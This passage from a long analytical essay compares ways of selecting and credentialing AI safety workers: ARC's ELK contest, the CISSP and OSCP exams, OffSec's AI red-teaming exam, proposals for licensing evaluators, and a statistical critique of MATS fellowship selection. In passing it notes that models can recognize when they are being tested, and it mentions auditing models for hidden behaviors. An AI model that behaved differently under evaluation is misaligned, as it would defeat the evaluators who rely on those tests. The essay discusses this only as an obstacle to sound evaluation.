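Karnofsky (2022), who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. An open contest lets such people try the work before they apply. ARC's announcement put more weight on helping people understand the problem well enough to contribute.

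People who already knew the field didn't need much time. Karnofsky, who had little formal technical education but had discussed AI safety with Christiano for years, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible. Cotra guessed that 20 hours would have given her about an even chance of a $5,000 prize. One ARC employee suggested that someone with a technical degree and no background in alignment might be a good fit for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours, but added that failing to do so didn't show that someone was a bad fit. This benchmark is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested how well it predicts performance by following entrants into research jobs.

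Losing entrants learned little about their own ability, whereas a picoCTF player who fails at a hard task at least knows that the task has a solution. ARC warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one person who had spent a long time in "blind alleys" had picked up some basics of machine learning but wasn't sure whether this reflected their fitness for the field.

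At least one prizewinner ended up at ARC. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* now describes him as ARC's executive director. No public account credits the contest with the hire, and ARC might well have noticed him without it, since he has a doctorate in set theory and has worked at OpenAI.

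ARC did not treat a prize as a substitute for an interview. Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, from the same months, describes a plan to hire one or two researchers through a two-hour interview, a full day on site and, where possible, a longer trial. The contest had 32 prizes, so it could at most have produced a long shortlist for those jobs.

The prize money would also have paid for about six three-month internships at the $15,000 a month that ARC then offered. The contest let ARC see a little work from far more people, while internships would have let it watch six people revise their ideas, recover from mistakes and work with others. Both take up researchers' time. One participant, a manager at a nonprofit who took a week off to enter, thought the contest was a great way into alignment research but regretted that so few people could run one.

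The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have settled on judging candidates over a longer period. It now hires mainly through visiting positions that typically last ten weeks, and most of its team joined that way. This resembles a fellowship such as MATS, in which mentors judge people by working with them. A visiting program still has to find applicants, so ARC's choice doesn't prove that the contest failed. But the contest was probably more useful for attracting people than for choosing among them, and it did not clearly take fewer resources once judges' time is counted.

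### Proposals written by AI

The ELK contest took place before chatbots could write a decent entry. Today an entrant could give the ELK report to an AI model and get a fluent proposal within minutes. Judges would face the problem curl had in 2025, but unlike curl's maintainers, they couldn't ask for code that triggers the reported flaw. The 30-hour benchmark would also mean little.

One recent contest, FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs epistemic case study*, avoids the question by asking for ways to use AI to build trustworthy collections of knowledge about real cases. FLF had awarded more than $200,000 by October 2026 and told entrants that winners might be offered further funded work. The judges don't need to detect AI-written material, because skill with AI is part of what they assess. But a research group that wants to know whether a person can think through an unfamiliar problem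 alone would need a different method.

AI models could also play the breaker and reject weak proposals before a person reads them. This would save time only if their counterexamples were right, and the dispute over the fifth submission suggests that checking one can take a long time. Playing the builder-and-breaker game live would be a better safeguard. A judge could present a new counterexample and watch the entrant defend, revise or abandon the proposal. As with oral explanations in hacking contests, though, judges would have time to do this only for a shortlist.

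## CISSP, OSCP and credentials for AI evaluators

ARC's judges were still working out what counted as a good answer while the entries came in. A certification body has to decide that beforehand, and can then examine large numbers of people. Computer security has two well-known models. The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) tests broad knowledge and requires years of experience. The OffSec Certified Professional (OSCP) has candidates break into computers under supervision and write a report on how they did it.

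### Two kinds of exam

ISC2 (2024) says it was founded in 1989 and launched the CISSP in 1994. The certificate had 46 holders in its first year, and by March 2024 ISC2 counted more than 165,000.

The CISSP exam covers eight subjects, with weights ranging from 16% for risk management to 10% for software development security. Candidates answer between 100 and 150 mostly multiple-choice questions in up to three hours at a test center. ISC2's *CISSP Computerized Adaptive Testing* explains how the software chooses the questions. The software starts with a question well below the passing standard, re-estimates the candidate's ability after each answer, and picks a next question the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right. Strong and weak candidates therefore both get about half their questions right, but the strong ones get harder questions.

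After 100 questions, the CISSP exam ends as soon as the software can place the candidate above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. A candidate who reaches 150 questions without a decision passes if the final estimate of their ability meets the standard. Strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another.

ISC2 requires candidates for the full CISSP certificate to pass the exam and have five years of work experience in at least two of the exam's eight subjects. A relevant degree or another approved credential can replace one year. Someone who passes without the experience becomes an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to get it.

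OffSec, a security training company, requires no degree or experience for the OSCP. According to OffSec, candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines on a private network while a proctor supervises them, and they need 70 out of 100 points to pass. Three of the machines are separate targets worth 20 points each, ten for getting in and ten for taking full control. The other three are worth 40 points together and imitate a company network run with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Candidates start on that network with a working username and password, as if they had already stolen an employee's login.

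Each machine in the OSCP exam holds secret files that work like the flags in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, but candidates aren't told whether their submissions are correct. After the hacking portion ends, they have 24 hours to write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack. A candidate who captures the files but documents the attack badly may get no points for that machine. The report makes the exam more like a penetration tester's job than a CTF is, because a client needs to understand what the tester found.

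| | CISSP | OSCP |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 100–150 questions | Attack six machines and write a report |
| Time | Up to 3 hours | 23 hours 45 minutes, plus 24 hours for the report |
| Experience | Five years for the full certificate | None |
| Pass mark | 700 out of 1,000 | 70 out of 100 |
| Price | $749 for the exam | $2,749 for a year's subscription with training |
| Renewal | Every three years | None for OSCP, three years for OSCP+ |

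The CISSP price is from ISC2 and the OSCP price is from Coursera, which also describes a smaller package with one course and one exam attempt. CISSP holders also pay $135 a year, according to ISC2's *Certification Maintenance Handbook*, so the exam and the first three years of fees come to about $1,150. They need 120 credits of continuing education every three years, according to ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*, and ISC2 can revoke the certificate.

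OffSec revised its OSCP exam in November 2024. According to OffSec, candidates could previously earn up to ten bonus points before the exam. Someone with full marks on the three separate machines could use these to reach the 70 points needed to pass without breaking into the company network. Candidates now need at least ten points from that network to pass. HackerDNA's *OSCP+ Roadmap 2026* reports that those who pass now receive both the original OSCP, which never expires, and the OSCP+, which lasts three years.

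Employers learn only that someone passed either exam. ISC2 doesn't give numerical scores even to the candidates, and it allows up to four attempts in 12 months. A borderline candidate with a 30% chance of passing each time would have a 76% chance of passing within four attempts. A pass may be enough for a bank that needs a competent security manager, but it would be much less help in picking out the strongest few applicants for AI safety.

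### How the Defense Department created demand

In the mid-2000s, the US Defense Department's rule 8570 sorted many security jobs into categories and levels, and required the people in them, including contractors, to hold a certificate from an approved list. Infosec Institute's *Understanding the CISSP exam schedule* lists five categories that the CISSP qualifies people for, including the top level of technical jobs and the top two levels of management jobs.

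The department has since replaced 8570 with a broader set of rules, 8140. Under its 2023 manual, staff can now meet the basic requirement through approved education or training instead of a certificate, but they also have to show on the job that they can do the work.

A rule like 8570 raises the number of certificate holders whether or not the exam measures anything useful. The rule probably helped the CISSP grow, but the security workforce was growing too, and no public figures seem to separate the two effects. ISC2 (2026) reports more than 270,000 certified members and associates across all its certificates.

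The effect of CISSP on pay is just as hard to isolate. Holders have at least four years of security experience, so they would earn more than the average security worker even if the certificate had no effect on pay. A fair test would compare the later pay of people with similar experience who narrowly passed and narrowly failed. ISC2 presumably has the ability estimates needed to do this, but no such study seems to be public.

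There is little sign that the rule solved the department's quality problem. In 2013, years after the rule took effect, the department was re-evaluating its certification requirements, according to *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), a report by the National Research Council, an adviser to the US government. The report also cites a news story from that year in which experts called the department's staff undertrained. This doesn't show that certificates failed, since the staff might have been worse without them.

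### Whether a pass predicts good work

ISC2 regularly studies which tasks security professionals perform and updates the CISSP to match. The exam's questions are therefore likely to concern the job, but this isn't evidence that the exam predicts how well someone will do it. The National Research Council's committee might have reviewed such evidence, since its instructions covered performance-based measures, but it left out performance assessment because nobody had raised the subject at its three workshops.

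Employers who require a certificate can't easily find out whether it works, because they never see how people who failed the exam would have done the job. Even if they had exam scores for their staff, the scores would probably predict performance only weakly, because everyone on staff has passed. This effect, called range restriction, means that a low correlation within such a company would not prove the exam useless for assessing applicants.

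The OSCP looks like a better test of job skills than the CISSP because its tasks resemble the job. But every machine in the exam has a flaw, so candidates never have to conclude that a system is secure. They can also reset a machine they have broken, which professional testers can't do with a client's server. No public study seems to compare OSCP results with later job performance either.

### Certificates for beginners

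ISC2 also offers Certified in Cybersecurity, a certificate for people with no experience, whose exam costs $199. On the certificate's third anniversary, ISC2 (2025) reported that 67,000 members held it. Many beginners complain that they still can't find a job after earning such a certificate. This is plausible, since many teams in ISC2's 2024 survey had no entry-level staff.

An entry-level certificate shows that someone knows the basics, which does little to set them apart from 67,000 other people. Someone who passes the CISSP exam before gaining the required experience becomes an Associate and still has to find work. They have six years to gain five years of experience, which leaves one year for finding a job and any time out of work, or two years if they have a relevant degree.

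The National Research Council's committee warned in 2013 about employers who expect experience and credentials but don't train people themselves. A popular entry-level certificate could create the same problem in AI safety, since those 67,000 holders are about 60 times the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field.

### When a field is ready

The committee's main subject was whether the United States should professionalize its security workforce. It distinguished between certification, which an employer may ask for or ignore, and licensure, in which the government forbids people to practice without a license. Its report set two conditions for taking steps toward either:

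- **The occupation is well defined.** It has stable skills, stable roles, clear career ladders and agreed ethical standards.
- **The workforce has a known deficiency.** There is credible evidence of missing skills, doubtful practitioners or a lack of accountability.

Even then, the benefits had to outweigh the drawbacks. A certificate gives employers information about a candidate, but it can make them falsely certain about who is best for a job. The committee also described the risks of obsolescence, where the skills tested may be out of date by the time everyone has agreed on them, and ossification, where people stop developing their skills beyond what the standard requires.

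Schneier's *Is Cybersecurity a Profession?* (2013) summed up the committee's answer as "no". That is a fair summary for security as a whole, but the committee still encouraged efforts to certify particular skills, according to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity Field Not Ready to Be Professionalized, Study Finds* (2013). The committee preferred to encourage certificates rather than require them, at least while demand for workers exceeded supply.

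Digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, was the only specialty where the committee found a widely accepted case for professionalizing immediately. The law defines much of the work there. Even so, two federal organizations had opposite policies on certification. One wanted all its forensic experts certified so that courts would trust them. The other discouraged it because a good expert might fail an exam, and a lawyer could then use that to attack the expert's testimony.

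Certificates help most when an employer can't judge skill directly, as in a small company with no security expert. They can also show that a person is committed to the field. But people at the committee's workshops said that some of the most talented people who track attackers for a living had no formal training and might refuse to get any just to satisfy a hiring rule. A few certificate holders left their certificates off their résumés because some employers thought less of applicants who had them.

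Critics and defenders of certificates can both be right, because they have different employers in mind. A strong security team can test applicants itself and loses good people if it insists on a certificate. A small company may have no better way to choose than by certificate. Most AI safety research groups can test applicants themselves, but companies that buy AI audits are often in the small company's position when they choose an auditor.

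### Exams when candidates have AI

AI has given supervised exams an advantage over open contests and bounties, because a proctor can stop candidates from using it. OffSec banned chatbots early, and ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* called it the second major IT organization to do so. OffSec compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person, and worries that candidates would rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. Its general policy exempts only OSEE, an advanced exam. If proctors enforce the ban well, an OSCP pass is now better evidence of unaided skill than a high rank in an open contest.

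Security workers use AI in their jobs, though, and other exams allow for this. TCM Security's *AI tools and certification exams* lets candidates use AI as support if they disclose where, why and how they used it. They may not use it to generate their answers or replace their own understanding. Graders may find it hard to tell support from replacement when the main evidence is the candidate's own account.

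OffSec takes a very different approach in its newer AI Red Teamer exam, OSAI, which it designed for the active use of AI. It warns that people who don't use AI will probably find the exam extremely hard. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company network that contains both AI and ordinary systems. Each target with an AI flaw is worth 15 points, and most ordinary targets are worth ten. The total of 100 implies that five targets have AI flaws, worth 75 points together, and that the ordinary targets are worth only 25. The pass mark is 75, so nobody can pass on ordinary hacking alone.

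The network also has two machines with no flaw, and AuditBench has no equivalent. The two machines carry no points, so a candidate who attacks them loses only time.

OSAI measures what a person and an AI can do together, which many employers need to know. But it would stop measuring the person if an AI agent could pass with almost no guidance, as happened at the top of picoCTF. OffSec could check this by having agents take each new version of the exam alone, and could publish their scores so that employers can see how much a human candidate had to add.

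### What current AI certificates test

Most other AI certificates test knowledge, as the CISSP does. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance that covers the laws, policies and practices organizations use to manage AI. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, has separate credentials for auditing AI, managing its security and managing its risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, developed its Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate with Northeastern University. The certificate covers the security, governance and responsible use of AI systems.

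This knowledge helps a company that has bought an AI product use it lawfully. None of these certificates requires the holder to find a hidden goal in a model or design a test for a dangerous capability, so an employer should not take "AI safety expert" to mean an alignment researcher.

The rules for keeping these credentials are fairly light, given how quickly AI changes. According to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIR?*, holders of its AI risk credential need 30 hours of further education over three years, a quarter of what the CISSP requires, and can count the same hours toward ISACA's other certificates. The IAPP requires 20 credits every two years, according to its *Certification Maintenance Fee*. Meeting either requirement doesn't show whether a holder could still pass the current exam.

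### Britain's planned profession

The British government wants to build a profession around AI assurance, which means measuring and reporting whether AI systems are trustworthy. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the sector already employs 12,500 people in the UK. That is over ten times McAleese's worldwide count of people working on AI safety, so most of them must be doing other work, such as checking hiring software for bias or checking that companies comply with data law.

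The roadmap provides some evidence for the National Research Council's second condition. Assurance firms say they struggle to find people with the right mix of skills, and they mostly train auditors themselves. One practitioner says in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, "There's no university course for this." AI certificates exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues one.

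The first condition is much further from being met. The government admits that nobody has yet established which combination of skills an assurance professional needs, and it says that creating a regulated body and professional standard now may be premature. It plans to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, then consider certification or registration. Auditing could come first because it is relatively mature.

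The government also considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use, or accrediting the firms, but decided that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from either. It warned that certifying methods might imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slower to change. The same objection applies to an exam for individuals, because an examiner has to decide which methods earn marks. The roadmap doesn't explain why people would be easier to certify than the methods they use.

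Progress has been slow enough to leave time for this problem. The consortium that will do the work started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS has an interest in the result because it registers professionals. In a BCS survey reported in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% of respondents wanted registration for IT professionals in high-impact AI roles. The survey is evidence of demand for accountability, but it doesn't show that anyone knows what to examine.

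### Licensing evaluators in the United States

In the United States, people disagree about whether the government should license the outside evaluators who test advanced models. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

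The National Research Council's report gives a good reason to doubt that a license could certify technical competence yet. A licensed engineer who approves a bridge is supposed to know with some certainty that it will stand. The committee thought nobody had equivalent knowledge about software, and AI evaluators are in a worse position because models can recognize when they are being tested. A license might lead the public to believe that an approved model is as safe as an approved bridge.

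Licensing would also limit the supply of evaluators. If a license required five years of experience, as the CISSP does, many of the hundred or so evaluators McAleese counted would probably not qualify.

Advocates of licensing have a stronger case when they argue from evaluators' conduct. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can avoid the strict ones, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. A government that licenses evaluators can revoke the licenses of those who hide conflicts of interest or misreport results, without having to settle which evaluation method is best. A sensible first license would therefore require independence, disclosure and accurate records, and leave technical exams until later.

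### Which AI safety tasks an exam could cover

The main case for early credentials is that outsiders need them. An unknown person can take the OSCP without a degree or a patron. Writing an exam would also make experienced evaluators state what they think a competent evaluator can do. If they don't write one, governments and companies may build their rules around existing certificates, as the Defense Department did with the CISSP.

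The opposing worry is that an exam would keep immature methods in use. For example, students preparing for an exam on batch text completion, the most successful tool in AuditBench, would learn a technique that rarely helped with the hardest models. If employers then required the certificate, courses would keep teaching the technique and auditors would have less reason to look for a better one.

How serious this risk is depends on the task.

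| Task | Do experts agree on the method? | Can an examiner check the result? | Suitable test today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an application built on AI | Largely, but techniques change fast | Yes, with flags | Practical exam that expires quickly |
| Testing a stated claim about a model | Yes, for the statistics | Yes, against a known failure rate | Practical exam |
| Applying AI laws and standards | Partly | Yes, for what the rules require | Knowledge exam |
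| Finding a hidden behavior | No | Mainly if someone planted it | Exercise in a course |
| Deciding whether a test measures the right danger | No | Rarely | None |
| Conceptual alignment research | No | Rarely | None |

The best subject for a new exam is probably how to test a stated claim. Suppose a developer claims that a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and the examiners know from a very large sample that it really misses 10%. A candidate who tries 40 requests will see about four failures instead of the expected two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One who tries 400 will see about 40 instead of 20, and can confidently reject the claim. The examiners could check whether the candidate chose a fair sample, tried enough requests and reported the uncertainty correctly. The security engineer learned this skill while testing OLMo at DEF CON, and the same statistics will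 apply to newer models.

A certificate in attacking AI applications should expire much sooner than OSCP+, which lasts three years. Developers release applications that are harder to attack several times in that period, and someone who passed in 2024 may have relied on tricks that no longer work. Frequent retests would cost candidates more, so an exam meant to find unknown people would need a low fee or a sponsor.

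Finding hidden behaviors may become a suitable exam task if skill at finding planted flaws turns out to carry over to natural ones. Until then, a certificate in alignment auditing would mainly be evidence that its holder can find the kinds of flaws examiners know how to plant.

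## MATS: how AI safety selects its researchers

No exam yet covers most alignment research. AI safety relies mainly on mentored research fellowships instead, and MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one of the best documented. Its records make it possible to check whether the tests people pass to get in predict how well they do afterward. Such a check seems to be missing for the CISSP and the OSCP.

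### How the fellowship works

The main program runs full time for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. According to MATS, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager on its staff. Fellows usually write a research plan midway through and present their work at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent rounds about 80% of those who applied got one.

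MATS pays its fellows, whereas candidates have to pay for security certificates. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and also covered housing, meals and travel. This lets people without savings take part, but a summer class of 126 costs at least $3.4 million before housing and staff.

Mentors used to review their own applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how one applicant wrote answers to questions from 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them. The applicant accepted an offer from another mentor, whose questions they had not had time to answer.

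In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks. Language models screened out those who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against set criteria. On the empirical track, by far the largest, the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. People who advanced applied to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

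| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who received no offer went on a waiting list. Nearly two thirds of applicants did not reach the mentors' review, mostly because of grades given by a language model. Applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a form allows it. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that people who cheated on one of the tests scored high but that mentors rarely ranked them. It does not state whether the mentors noticed something wrong or already knew about the cheating.

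### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

These figures come from MATS's selection analysis (2026), a website with 31 short analyses dated May 10. The website names no author, but the analyses use MATS's internal records and recommend changes to the next round in the first person, so MATS's staff or someone working for them probably wrote them. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are more reliable. For example, the text of *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* says that applicants whom mentors ranked did visibly better on a policy writing test than those they didn't rank, but the table gives both groups an average of 3.2.

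In the three rounds before summer 2026, MATS used a standard programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they got in and how mentors rated them during the fellowship. The mentor ratings are averaged over four scales: skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission.

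The analysis uses the AUC, or "area under the curve", to measure how well the test predicted admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1. For the ratings, the analysis uses a correlation, which is close to zero if fellows with high test scores tend to get the same ratings as everyone else.

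| Round | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Fellows in that correlation | Variance in ratings explained by the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 | 26% |

Across pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant in round 9, the admitted applicant had the higher coding test score 78% of the time. But among the people admitted, higher scorers did not get better ratings in the program. The unnamed author calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS's website still listed coding assessments among the possible application steps for autumn 2026.

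MATS used the test to help choose people, so the scores were bound to predict admission to some extent, which explains half of the paradox. If a program admitted only the highest scorers, the scores would predict admission with an AUC of 1 even if the test measured nothing useful.

The last column comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which adds education, experience and, in rounds 8 and 9, reviewers' scores. According to its text, these features explain less than 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings, where 100% would mean predicting every rating exactly. However, the table gives 34% and 26% for the last two rounds.

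Even the table's figures are too optimistic. The author tested each formula on the same 55 to 67 people used to fit it, so some of its apparent accuracy comes from coincidence. Judging by the notes on method, the formulas used five features for round 7 and nine for the later rounds. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variance among the 57 people in round 7, which is more than the real features did. Nine would explain about 14% in round 8 and 17% in round 9. The applications in those two rounds probably did contain some information about later ratings, but less than the table suggests.

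### What selection does to a correlation

Coding skill may still matter for AI safety research. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so range restriction may be hiding a real relationship between coding skill and their ratings. Range restriction also makes certificates hard to evaluate.

Suppose that the correlation between coding scores and ratings would be 0.4 if every applicant took part. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so coding scores would account for 16% of the variance in ratings and everything else for 84%. Now suppose that selection halves the spread of coding scores. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the coding scores' contribution falls to a quarter of its size, from 16 parts to 4. The other 84 parts stay the same. Coding now accounts for 4 parts in 88, or about 4.5%, and the square root of that is a correlation of 0.21. As a formula, with r for the true correlation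 and u for the share of the spread that remains:

observed correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²) = 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ √0.88 = 0.21

A single MATS round is too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.21. With 57 to 71 people, a real correlation of that size would give a statistically significant result only about 35 to 42% of the time. MATS would need about 175 rated fellows to detect it four times out of five.

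Across all 198 fellows in the three rounds, the correlation is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.06. If the true correlation is 0.4, halving the spread of scores would reduce it to 0.21, which is outside that interval, so range restriction can't explain the result by itself. Halving the spread is also a fairly severe assumption. The analysis doesn't give the spread of scores among fellows, but it would have fallen by about 40% if MATS had rejected everyone below the median and then ignored the test. If MATS only gave the score some weight among other things, the fall may have been closer to 10%.

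Selecting on several qualities at once can have a stronger effect, and can even turn a positive correlation negative. Suppose applicants score from 1 to 3 in coding and in research, the two scores are unrelated, and a program admits everyone with a total of at least 5. Anyone admitted with a 2 in coding must have a 3 in research. Those with a 3 in coding may have a 2 or a 3 in research, so they average 2.5 in research. If mentors care mostly about research, the better coders among those admitted will get lower ratings on average, even though coding raises ratings a little.

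This happens because the program gives coding more weight than mentors do. If mentors valued coding and research equally, they would still rate the better coders in the example higher. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero if MATS had relied too heavily on the coding test, as well as if the test were useless. The results support giving the test less weight, but they don't show that MATS could admit people who can't program.

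Two smaller analyses fit this reading. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly mentor one group of fellows and have their own five-hour engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares 87 people's results on that test with their earlier scores. The correlation was 0.05 for MATS's composite score and 0.15 for the coding test. Both confidence intervals include zero, but they extend to 0.26 and 0.36 respectively, and everyone who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection.

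MATS also advanced 14 people to mentors whom it would otherwise have rejected, because they scored in the top tenth on the coding test. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked five of them, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. That comparison makes the test look better than it should, because the lowest 14 had composite scores near zero, while the strong coders averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone on the empirical track who reached mentors. Mentors ranked 19% of that whole group and 36% of the coders, but 14 people are too few to be sure of the difference. Still, a coding test may sometimes find people whose written applications understate their ability, as hacking contests did for security.

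*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes a similar problem at a student group's fellowship, where interview scores did not predict how involved people later became. Readers raised range restriction as a possible explanation there too. The group replied that it had admitted most applicants in its spring rounds, so range restriction should have had a weaker effect in those rounds.

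### What the mentors' ratings measure

The ratings may also be a poor measure of research ability. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation across the four scales. A fellow with a high mark for research execution usually also has one for commitment to the mission. This could be a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every specific rating, or good researchers may really be better on all four scales. We can't tell which from the ratings. Mentors also rate people they chose themselves, and some probably mark more generously than others.

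Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. Completed applications rose from 878 in round 7 to 1,296 in round 9. The larger pool may not have produced better fellows, or mentors may have come to expect more of them.

MATS also judges fellows by reviewers' grades of their research plans and by whether they later publish, but both measures are only weakly related to the mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between the plan grades and the mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 in round 7 to 0.11 in round 8 and 0.06 in round 9. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published anything.

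Unlike checks of a captured flag, these measures can disagree. A test that predicted mentors' ratings might not predict publications, and neither good ratings nor publications are the same as making AI safer. Publications are easier to measure than good judgment. But in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the reviewers' score for past publications was the strongest predictor of later ones in rounds 8 and 9, so a program that relied on that score to select for publications would favor people who had already had the chance to publish.

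### Where alumni go

By MATS's own count, 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded active startups in the field. Alumni surveys tend to reach people who are still in the field, so these figures may be too high. *MATS alumni impact analysis* describes an earlier survey in which 46% of alumni responded and 78% of those worked on alignment. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

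A high share also wouldn't show that MATS caused it. The 5.7% of applicants who are accepted probably had a good chance of finding such work anyway. The 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would make a useful comparison group, since mentors wanted them too. If most of them have AI safety jobs in two years, the fellowship itself may matter less than the placement figures suggest.

MATS also asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them. Of the 123 who responded, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying text contradicts these figures, saying alumni named skills less often than connections and résumés.

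MATS is partly a certificate, since the résumé line and the reference both help fellows by persuading employers. The reference is more informative because a mentor who has worked with someone for three months has seen how they respond when an experiment fails, which a multiple-choice exam can't test. Getting in is weaker evidence, because applications predict later ratings poorly. An employer who interviews only MATS fellows is relying heavily on a selection process that probably rejects many people who would have done just as well.

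### ARENA, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship

MATS is one of several programs, each with a different role, that help people interested in AI safety start careers in it. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, dates this stage of the field's growth from 2022, when AI began to attract wider attention and a community was already prepared to train newcomers.

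| Program | Main job | What an employer learns |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Finding people and teaching them the basics | The person finished a course |
| ARENA | Practice in technical skills | The person has done hard exercises |
| MATS | Verifying skill and placing people | A mentor's opinion of several months' work |
| Anthropic's fellowship | Recruitment by one employer | Anthropic sees the work itself |

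BlueDot reaches by far the most people. It has trained over 7,000 since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that is not a very strong source. That is several times McAleese's count of the whole field, so most of them can't have taken AI safety jobs. Many may have only wanted to understand the subject, or may use what they learned in other work.

Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The next round lasts four months and should begin in January 2027. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), applicants need strong Python skills but don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic reports that 25 to 50% of earlier fellows received full-time offers. The fellowship works as a long job interview, and it is a much better test than a coding exercise because the employer sees people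 do the actual work. But the program now also has tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, and some fellows work on making models more capable, so not all offers are for jobs in AI safety.

### Mentors, jobs and experienced outsiders

In the winter 2024–25 round, the number of fellows MATS could accept was limited by its places and by how many mentors it trusted, not by a shortage of senior researchers with time to mentor. *MATS mentor selection*, by Filan and Kidd, reports that 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to accept only 80.

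Filan and Kidd call their solution a "chain of trust". MATS's staff chose 12 advisers, the advisers rated the would-be mentors, and the accepted mentors chose the fellows. MATS generally took mentors who scored at least 7 out of 10. One reader objected that outsiders couldn't audit the chain from the published statistics about the advisers, and MATS later named some of the advisers. The chain can work well if the people at the top have good judgment. But if they share a blind spot, the mentors and fellows may well have it too, and MATS has no independent measure of research quality that would reveal it.

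Mentoring is also hard to expand because it takes senior researchers' time. At an hour a week for 12 weeks, 126 fellows need at least 1,500 hours, and doubling the number of fellows would roughly double that.

Even if MATS could train many more people, the extra graduates might not find jobs. At the growth rate McAleese estimated, the field of technical AI safety grows by perhaps 130 to 150 people a year, which is about the size of one MATS summer class. MATS ran another round this autumn, and other programs have graduates too. Departures create some openings, and some fellows start organizations or return to a doctorate. But employers often receive hundreds of applications for a single post and still leave it open for months, because they fear a bad hire more than a vacancy.

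Experienced professionals from other fields often have particular trouble. They describe hiring processes that last months, with unpaid tests, little feedback and interviewers who can't judge their credentials. MATS welcomes all backgrounds and does not require experience in AI safety, but parts of its 2026 process probably worked against such people:

- **Relevance.** MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with equal marks on everything would lose a fifth of their composite score for coming from a distant field.
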